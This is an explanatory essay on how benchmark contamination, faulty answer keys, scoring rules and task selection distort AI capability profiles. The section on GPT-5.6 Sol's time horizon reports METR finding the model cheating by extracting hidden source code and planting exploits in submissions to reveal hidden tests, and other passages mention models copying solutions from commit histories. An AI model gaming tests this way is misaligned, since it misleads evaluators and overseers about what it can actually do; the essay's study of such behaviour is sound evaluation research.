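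Coding agents also do worse on altered tasks. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. When Qin and colleagues repeated the test, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the originals leaked.

The evidence about Kimi is more direct. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for coding agents, requires a harmony in the style of Bach, and its hidden grading program checks four vocal ranges that are not in the instructions. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges. When it was solving tasks normally, its output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automated judge identified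 these rules, so the counts are approximate.

Evidence about the leading closed models is thinner. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could reconstruct missing parts of test questions. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. This suggests they had memorised some benchmark items, but patterns in the answer options can also make a missing part easy to guess. The test doesn't measure how many points memorisation adds to a score.

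### Problems with no published answer

Leaks are a poor explanation for the highest peaks when nobody had published answers that the model could copy. A model that solves an open problem in mathematics, such as one posed by Paul Erdős, can't have copied the solution unless a forgotten paper contains it. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems each year, so leaked answers are also unlikely to explain Gemini Deep Think's gold-medal score in 2025. Unpublished test items offer similar protection, as with the ARC-AGI-3 games on which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

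These results show that a peak exists in contest mathematics and in that kind of game. They don't show how broad the peak is, because a model may have trained on many problems of the same type. Solved open problems also provide little evidence about reliability unless the developer reports how many the model attempted.

Scores on older public tests remain uncertain, especially in programming, where a model may have seen both the task and its grading rules. The uncertainty is mostly about how high the peaks are. DeepSeek and Hy3 still averaged 76.5% and 78.6% after losing credit for every leaked item, so strong results on these tests don't depend on leaks.

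### Are mathematics and code more contaminated?

The evidence is better for code than for mathematics. Apart from the false alarms on WinoGrande, HumanEval had the highest leak rate of the 20 benchmarks for all four base models. In mathematics, ERNIE reproduced most of GSM8K from memory but none of MATH-500. It reproduced even more of OpenBookQA, which isn't about mathematics or code. Leak rates therefore differ as much within mathematics as between subjects, perhaps because people copy some benchmarks more than others.

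Xiao and Cheng ranked 47 older public models on four benchmarks, using the original questions and then the paraphrases, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. They found good evidence that a model had gained more from leaks than its peers in only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark, one in mathematics and two in general knowledge.

But a model's profile can be inaccurate even when the ranking of models is stable. If leaks added ten points to every model's mathematics score and nothing to its reading score, the models would keep their order on both tests, but each would have a false peak in mathematics. Xiao and Cheng acknowledge that their method can't detect contamination that all the models share.

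The 20 benchmarks in Qin and colleagues' study are also all text-only, so they can't show whether leaks have raised scores on clock reading and other visual tasks where models look weak. A leak in those tasks would hide a weakness, and it could add more points than the same leak would in mathematics because the scores are lower to begin with.

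## Can faulty questions and scoring rules distort the picture?

Leaked questions raise a model's score, while faulty ones usually lower it, because the marking rejects correct answers. If 10% of a test's items have a wrong answer key, a model that solves everything scores 90%, and readers may conclude that a tenth of the material is beyond it. More generally, if a share f of the items reject correct answers, and a model would get a fraction a right with perfect marking, then:

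observed score = (1 − f) × a

If a fraction f of a test's questions mark correct answers wrong, a model that deserves a score of a loses f × a, so it loses most where it is strongest. When f is 10%, the model loses ten points on a test where it deserves 100% and three points where it deserves 30%. Leaks add most to weak scores, so either error tends to flatten a model's profile when it is equally common on every test.

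Faulty items make up a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. If 10% of items are faulty and models are always marked wrong on them, faulty items account for 18% of the failures of a model that gets 50% of the sound items right, but 69% for a model that gets 95% right. An audit of only the questions that strong models get wrong is therefore likely to find many faulty ones.

### Audits of coding benchmarks

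SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. A model must read the report and change the code so that it passes hidden tests written for the original human fix. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that even this set had serious faults. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they flagged. The audit found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

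The most common fault was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another, the original fix dealt with three problems and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82 and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months, so flaws in the benchmark could explain much of the apparent slowdown.

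Some models can still pass the faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release history. A test that rejects valid solutions can therefore reward a model that saw the answer in training.

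OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The two counts exclude any broken tasks that the filter missed.

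This audit also found errors that help models. Some tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. The agents found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. The earlier audit was unlikely to find such tasks because it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble passing.

Models can therefore pass some of the tasks counted as broken. Excluding tasks whose tests are too lenient, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark is broken. If those tasks were all impossible, no model could score above about 77%, but the best score on the public tasks was 80.3%. At least a few points must therefore have come from tasks with faults such as over-strict tests or misleading instructions. A model might guess a missing requirement from nearby code, remember it, or find it somewhere it shouldn't look. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent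 of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

OpenAI didn't publish corrected scores with either audit. We know the old scores are unreliable, but not how far any particular model would rise or fall with corrected ones.

### The revision of FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, provides better evidence of how corrections change scores. The problems typically take a researcher several hours, and the hardest 50 formed Tier 4. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be conservative.

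In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review before any new scores. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, a total of 42% of the original 350.

Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the old version. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the revised version were higher "across the board", while the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the revised Tier 4, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75%. Some of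 the rise may have come from removing problems, which can also make a test easier.

Smaller corrections can favour particular models. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a grading error on one problem, and the models that turned out to have solved it were all versions of GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. Epoch also corrected the wording of another problem but reran it only on models that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, which saved effort but meant weaker models could not gain the point.

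Scoring can also count technical failures as wrong answers. When Gemini 3 Pro's connection kept failing on 3 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, Epoch AI marked them incorrect. The model scored 19%, or about nine problems, and leaving out the three failures would raise that only to 20%. The same failures would have lowered a nearly perfect score by about six points.

### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

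Even with perfect questions, a test can give very different results under different scoring rules. SWE-bench and FrontierMath give a point for complete success and none otherwise. Under that rule, small errors compound, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step of a ten-step task right, independently of the other steps, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of completing the task.

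Partial credit gives a higher score, but the size of the increase depends on whether the model can continue after a mistake. It completes 90% of the steps on average if it can, but only 59% if the first mistake ends the task.

| Success per step | Tasks fully completed | Steps completed, if it carries on | Steps completed, if the first mistake ends the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 59% |
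| 95% | 60% | 95% | 76% |
| 99% | 90% | 99% | 95% |

All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates small differences on long tasks. If a model succeeds at 90% of steps and a person at 99%, the model is nine percentage points behind on one-step tasks but more than 50 behind on ten-step tasks. Someone might conclude that the model lacks the ability to plan, when it makes the same kind of occasional mistake on short and long tasks.

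The 35% is still a valid score. A customer who wants a flight booked gains nothing from an assistant that completes nine steps and books the wrong date. Partial credit can hide this weakness, especially if the benchmark awards many points for easy steps such as opening the right website. The all-or-nothing score is better for judging whether an assistant can finish the work, though the score per step gives better evidence of where the failures come from. An evaluator who uses different rules for different tasks will create unevenness in the results.

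Measuring how much partial credit raises scores requires scoring the same model on the same tasks with and without it. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, the figures of 20.6% for full completion and 72.6% with partial credit come from different models and different sets of tasks, so the 52-point difference doesn't measure the effect of partial credit.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

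Scoring rules can also make steady progress look sudden. In the table, success per step rises from 90% to 99%, while full completion rises from 35% to 90%. Researchers debated this effect when larger language models seemed to acquire some abilities abruptly, which they called emergent abilities.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric often produced the apparent jumps in ability. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics. One required an exact match with the answer, and the other gave credit only when the model preferred the correct option. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3-family models' arithmetic answers by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement looked gradual.

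Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper that popularised the term, replied that people often want an exact answer. Someone who asks for a sum has little use for a number that is nearly right. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that, even with continuous metrics, some abilities appeared only after a model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a threshold.

The models in this dispute are now old, but a sudden peak in one skill may still partly reflect all-or-nothing marking. Scoring the same answers under both rules would show whether it does. Du and colleagues' result is a good reason not to assume that every jump will disappear.

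### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a model passes by breaking the rules. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a forbidden strategy, instead of solving the task as intended. Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer in one task, and in others it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

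| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, or roughly four and a half doublings. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months on METR's software tasks, and at that rate the gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The choice also determines how Sol ranks against Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon METR had put at 16 hours or more.

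METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model does the job as instructed. But a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule can understate its ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. All three estimates also depend on METR noticing the cheating, and METR thinks prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often models cheat.

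Discarding the attempts in which a model cheated left no data for several long tasks that are especially informative. It could also bias the result upwards if a model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Long tasks were already scarce. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take people 16 hours or more, so an estimate of 71 or 270 hours is weak evidence of how a model would do on tasks that long.

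METR instead relied on the long-term trend, and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, to judge that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Which errors change a peak?

The direction of an error depends on whether it denies credit for good work or gives credit for bad work.

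| Error or scoring rule | Effect on a capability profile |
|---|---|
| Answer key or test rejects correct answers | Lowers peaks most, because strong models lose more points |
| Test accepts incomplete answers | Raises peaks and can hide gaps |
| Cheating counts as success | Raises peaks and can create false ones |
| Cheating counts as failure | Lowers a peak if the model could have solved the task honestly |
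| All-or-nothing scoring of long tasks | Deepens gaps on long tasks |
| Generous partial credit | Hides failures to finish |

The FrontierMath revision mainly changed how large a strength mathematics appeared to be. Few people could solve any of these problems, so a model that solved half of them was already exceptional at mathematics by human standards. Software also remains a strength for GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, because that is more than a full working day for a skilled person.

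Whether a faulty question creates a gap between models and people depends on how the evaluator obtained the human baseline. Suppose people average 60% on a sound test, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a model scores 90%, which is a z-score of 2. If 10% of the items are faulty and everyone's correct answers to them are marked wrong, the human average falls to 54%, the standard deviation to 13.5 points and the model's score to 81%. The z-score is still 2, provided the faults fall evenly on easy and hard items.

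If the evaluator assumes that people would score 100%, the error doesn't cancel, and the model appears to be 19 points behind people instead of 10. This mistake is easy to make with SWE-bench, where every task comes with a human fix that passes the tests. The fix passes because the project's developers wrote the tests to fit it. Another competent programmer, working only from the task description, could fail the same tests as the model.

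## How does the choice of tasks and examples create peaks and gaps?

The choice of tasks can make a capability profile misleading even when every question is sound and every score is accurate. Suppose a model's z-scores on a very large set of tasks follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its jaggedness index is 0.5. If a journalist describes only the best 5% and the worst 5% of these results, the index for those tasks is about 1.05.

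People select results in at least three ways. Some look for questions that make models fail. *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, uses prompts chosen partly for shock value. Test designers often keep the items that models get wrong and discard the rest. Both practices make the gaps in a model's profile look deeper. Companies publicise their models' best successes, which makes the peaks look higher.

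### What a failure filter does to easy questions

Suppose five leading models each have a 98% chance of answering any of 1,000 easy questions correctly. A test designer gives every model four attempts at every question and keeps a question if any attempt fails. The chance that all 20 attempts at a question succeed is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the designer keeps about 332 questions. At least one leading model has failed each of these questions, even though they are no harder for any model than the discarded ones.

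New attempts would show this, because each model would get about 98% of the 332 questions right. The effect is larger with one model and one attempt. The model misses about 20 of the 1,000 questions, so it scores 0% on a test made of those 20. On a second attempt it would get about 98% of them right, because it had missed them only through bad luck.

Now suppose one of the five models always fails ten of the questions. The filter keeps those ten and about 329 others, so only 3% of the resulting test reflects a real weakness. Four new attempts per model at each question would identify the ten, because the weak model would fail all four, while a model with a 98% success rate would almost never do so.

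### Adversarial filtering

Deliberately filtering items this way is called adversarial filtering. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes two early examples. Researchers built HellaSwag, a 2019 test of everyday situations, by using models to remove easy items and write wrong answer options. For ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, people had an incentive to write new items that fooled a model, and they learned immediately whether each one had.

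Phang and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by applying one method to four existing tests, with 18 different models as the filter. The method trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of the questions, removes the questions that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. On MNLI, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% on the full set. With the strongest model as the filter, none scored above 45% on the remaining questions, which isn't far above guessing.

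The ranking of models also changed with the filter, and a model did especially badly when the filter was built on the same base model. Items on which human annotators disagreed were more likely to pass the filter. These models are now old, but the selection effects don't depend on their age.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level academic questions released in early 2025, used a similar filter. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), its makers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, while chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests. Much of that gap came from the filter, since any model used to screen the questions would score near zero at first by design.

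Keeping only questions that models fail also concentrates faulty questions, since even a strong model fails when the answer key is wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or unphysical reference answers for 16 of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. This is consistent with such a concentration, but the study covered only questions that needed several steps of reasoning, so 16% isn't an estimate for the whole exam.

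ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles chosen to be solvable by people and hard for AI systems. Choosing puzzles this way can create a gap even when people and AI perform equally well on the full set of candidate puzzles. Suppose people reliably solve half of 1,000 puzzles and an AI system reliably solves half, with no relationship between the two halves. People then solve 250 puzzles that the AI can't, and a test made of those 250 gives people 100% and the AI 0%. The AI also solves 250 puzzles that people can't, and a test made of those would reverse the scores.

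Retesting would not close either gap, because none of the results in this example came from luck. The AI can't solve those 250 puzzles, but it would be a mistake to treat them as typical.

### The case for and against hard items

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Filtering for such examples can remove every item that tests a skill the filtering model already has, even if that skill is essential to the task. It also rewards models for being different rather than better. A new model that makes as many errors as the old one, but on other questions, will score higher because the filter has removed the questions it would miss. They note that anyone could build an unreasonable test for any imperfect model using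 only its errors.

The argument for hard items is that easy ones provide little information about progress, as Bowman and Dahl themselves point out. A few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%. An improvement from 98% to 98.1% removes the same proportion of errors, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items. Writing hard questions is cheaper than writing hundreds of thousands of easy ones.

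Both arguments are right, because they concern different uses of a test. A filtered benchmark can track whether models are improving on questions they used to get wrong, but it can't measure how large a gap is compared with the rest of a model's abilities, which is necessary to support a claim about jaggedness.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post spread widely because the models failed, so it is a selected example.

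Four days later the software company Opper published a larger test, Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, in which 42 of the 53 models chose "walk" on a single run. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 were right sometimes.

Individual results changed a lot between the two tests. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the single run and wrong on all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 was wrong on the single run and right on six of the ten repeats. But the overall share of correct answers hardly changed, from 11 of 53 single runs (21%) to 106 of 530 repeats (20%). Unlike the invented failures at a 2% error rate, this failure was real for most of the models.

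The question was also harder for people than the jokes implied. Opper's partner Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". On the ten repeats, 46 of the 53 models scored below that figure (the post says 48), although GPT-5's seven out of ten is effectively a tie. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* argues, among other things, that the question leaves the asker's intent ambiguous, according to R&D World's summary. The 28.5% of people who chose "walk" lend that some support, though some of them may have answered carelessly.

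The result also depended on the prompt. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question with the car wash 100 metres away. With no other instructions, it was wrong on all 20 attempts. Asking it to state the situation and the task before answering raised its score to 17 out of 20, while describing the user's car and where it was parked raised it to only 6. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the same reasoning instructions gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a perfect score on their own, but between 0% and 30% inside longer prompts of the kind used in real products.

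One question can't show how broad a weakness is. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for breadth with CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday questions. In each pair, one question has an unstated constraint and the other is nearly identical but lacks it. For example, one question involves a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and the other replaces the couch with a lamp. Human raters chose the pairs, and the researchers fixed the list before querying any model, so the models' failures could not influence the choice.

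When the constraint applied, the ten models were right 80% to 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the raters. The models did worst on questions like the car-wash one, where an object has to be at the destination, averaging 73% on those and 92% to 100% on the other types. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

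The second question in each pair revealed a different error. Models chose the cautious option 12% to 39% of the time when nothing required it, compared with 10% for the raters. A model that always answers "drive" would pass the car-wash question without taking the car into account. When both kinds of error are counted, only DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the raters, whose score is somewhat inflated because their agreement determined which pairs were included.

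So the viral failure pointed to a real but fairly narrow weakness. CORE-100 can't measure how often that weakness matters in everyday use, because all of its pairs come from situations where a tempting shortcut conflicts with a constraint.

### The same models on filtered and unfiltered questions

The SaliTrap benchmark makes the weakness look much larger. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, collected 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. They added numbers and other details that invite a calculation, then tested each candidate question on a strong model. If the model spotted the trap too easily, another model rewrote the question to hide the trap better. For the final set, they favoured questions that had caused the worst failures.

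Four models took both tests.

| Model | SaliTrap: trap avoided | CORE-100: right when the constraint applies | CORE-100: constraint applied when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.5% | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.2% | 92% | 31% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.8% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.4% | 99% | 12% |

The filter can't explain all of this difference. SaliTrap requires a model to object to the request in its own words, while CORE-100 offers two options, one of which is right. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the lowest score of the four on SaliTrap and the best balance of errors on CORE-100, so someone who saw only one of these benchmarks could draw the wrong conclusion about the model's common sense. Wu and colleagues say they designed SaliTrap to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often those weaknesses occur in everyday use.

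### Publicised successes

Selection works in the other direction when companies announce their models' achievements. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra resolved or made "substantial progress" on decades-old problems in mathematics and computer science, and notes that Anthropic and Google have also announced advances. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an "existence proof". They show that AI can sometimes do important research mathematics, but not how often it succeeds.

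In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Their benchmark also records failures, for one set of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

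GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during this run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because the disproof cost $405.

They then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it resolved five conjectures in total. The repeated attempts suggest that some of its successes were more reliable than others.

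| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra tried 56 of the other 63 conjectures two to five times each and resolved none. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. An announcement that mentioned only the cheapest success on each problem could truthfully report five important results for about $1,600.

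That makes it hard to interpret an earlier OpenAI estimate, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that the tokens needed to find solutions to its ten problems would cost roughly $2,000. The figure helps estimate the typical cost of research only if it includes spending on the problems that Astra tried and failed to solve. Epoch AI complains in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtained such results.

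The 3% score also has selection effects, which make Astra look weaker. The list includes only problems that nobody had solved by August 2026, so it excludes any that earlier AI systems had solved. Bloom estimates that AI had solved three to five problems of this calibre. He also chose hard problems for the list, so the score doesn't apply to Erdős problems in general. And a model can find a correct argument but fail to express it in Lean. When an OpenAI model resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, its proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code.

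By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The peak in mathematics is therefore broader than two solved problems suggest, but outsiders can't calculate a success rate from the release without knowing how many problems OpenAI's model attempted.

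Companies also choose which benchmark scores to publish. OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra, for example, gave the higher of its two ARC-AGI-3 scores. One case doesn't show how much this choice distorts capability profiles in general. Measuring that would require a list of every benchmark a company ran before a launch, published or not.

### Choosing tasks without knowing the results

The most direct remedy is to define a population of tasks and sample from it at random. Real conversations with chatbots are one possible population, but Bowman and Dahl point out that what people ask a product depends on what they think it can do. If users have given up asking a model to read clocks, a sample of its conversations will contain few such requests, and the gap will disappear from the profile. A list of the tasks in a particular job avoids this problem, although someone still has to decide which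 tasks to include.

Random samples also need to be large to catch rare failures. If a model fails 1% of the tasks in a population, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no failures. A sample of 300 reduces that chance to 5%. Discovering a weakness takes less effort with failure hunting, and an evaluator can then use a random sample to estimate how common the weakness is.

Any report should state how many tasks the evaluator tried, how many attempts each one got, and what they cost. Adamczewski and Bloom's list of repeated attempts is a good example, because it lets a reader distinguish a problem that Astra solved every time from one it solved once in three tries.

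Finally, evaluators should retest any items they selected because a model passed or failed them, and score only the new attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems in 2025. Each run solved six problems and together they solved eight, so they had only four in common. An evaluator who took the six successes from one run as problems GPT-5 Pro could solve would have seen it fail two of them in the other.

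## Can a model do something if it does it only most of the time?

GPT-5 Pro's score on those 48 problems is 12.5% if its two runs are averaged, 16.7% if a problem counts when either run solves it, and 8.3% if it counts only when both do. GPT-5 Pro solved four of the problems in only one run, and whether it "can" solve those four depends on how consistent it has to be.

Two standard measures cover the last two rules. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose a model has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt at an item, and the attempts are independent. It fails all k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

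pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its items, whose p may differ. With one attempt, both measures equal ordinary accuracy. The gap between them widens as k grows, so neither is very informative unless the evaluator reports k. A model that guesses at random on questions with four options has a pass@1 of 25% but a pass@16 of 99%. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly has a pass^100 of only 5%.

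### Chance errors and weak items

The same average accuracy can come from very different patterns of failure. In all three rows of this table, the model is right 97% of the time on average.

| Pattern | pass@4 | pass^4 | Chance that a failed item fails again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item has a 97% success rate | Over 99.9% | 88.5% | 3% |
| 88% of items never fail, and 12% succeed 75% of the time | Over 99.9% | 91.8% | 25% |
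| 97% of items never fail, and 3% always fail | 97% | 97% | 100% |

A single run can't distinguish these patterns, because each produces about 30 failures in 1,000 items. Rerunning those 30 items would produce about one failure in the first pattern, seven or eight in the second, and 30 in the third. The first model can occasionally fail on any item, while the others are weak on particular items.

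GPT-5 Pro's results clearly don't fit the first pattern. If it had the same 12.5% chance of solving each of the 48 problems, its two runs would have shared fewer than one solved problem on average, but they shared four.

Finding the items a model answers unreliably takes several runs. A model that gets an item right 75% of the time has a 32% chance of getting it right four times in a row, and a 10% chance of eight. If the model fails an item every time, the answer key may be wrong. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* found that label errors were common enough to hide real failures, and proposed "platinum" benchmarks that minimize such errors.

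If evaluators estimate pass^k from a few runs by raising the observed success rate to the kth power, the result is too high on average. For a model that gets an item right in five of six attempts, this method estimates pass^4 as (5/6)⁴, or 48%. A better method is to look at every way of choosing four of the six attempts and calculate the share that contain no failures. Five of the 15 combinations leave out the failure, so the estimate is 33%.

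### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* applies pass^k to elementary tasks. Kelly and colleagues collected failures that people had shared on social media, expanded them into a pilot set of 500 prompts, and identified 23 narrow skills. They then wrote new "seed" prompts that each tested one skill.

A seed had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and surprising for a leading model to fail. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In all, 321 seeds met these conditions. The finished exam has 136 families of four prompts and covers 20 skills.

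In Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, each family of prompts consists of a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but not the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model passes "family pass^4" only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total. "Family pass@4" gives credit for solving the family at least once. The models had no web search or code.

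Of the 544 prompts, 316 include an image and 228 are text only. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private to limit contamination.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4, where their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The weakest model still scored above 98% on family pass@4, so it looks almost as good as Astra on that metric despite being 74 points worse on family pass^4.

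The strict rule makes small error rates look large. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each of the 16 answers in a family right, it would pass only 61% of families. The top five models passed far more than that, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families.

Astra got 97.8% of answers right, so the same calculation gives 70%, but its actual figure is 92.4%. All of its errors were in the 7.6% of families it failed, so it must have got about 29% of the answers in those families wrong. Astra therefore resembles the second pattern in the table, with a few weak spots where it usually succeeds even there.

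Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the models. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. Only 58% of the prompts include images, so wrong answers were about twice as common on prompts with an image as on those without. More reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols.

### What the exam implies about other easy tasks

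The exam is good evidence that leading models are still inconsistent on some tasks that most people find easy. It can't show how often that happens on easy tasks in general, because the filter removed every seed that all five panel models answered correctly on all four attempts.

If the filter removed four out of five otherwise suitable families, and today's best models would pass all of those, the models' average on the unfiltered set would be 97.2% instead of 85.8%. The four-in-five figure is hypothetical, and estimating performance on easy tasks in general would require the real proportion.

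The filter is less of a problem for newer models than for the panel. Kelly and colleagues chose the seeds in May and June 2026, so models released later, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, were not used in the selection. A single error by Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, was also enough to keep a seed. But models from different companies often have the same weaknesses, so selecting seeds that some models fail probably still makes the exam harder for the rest.

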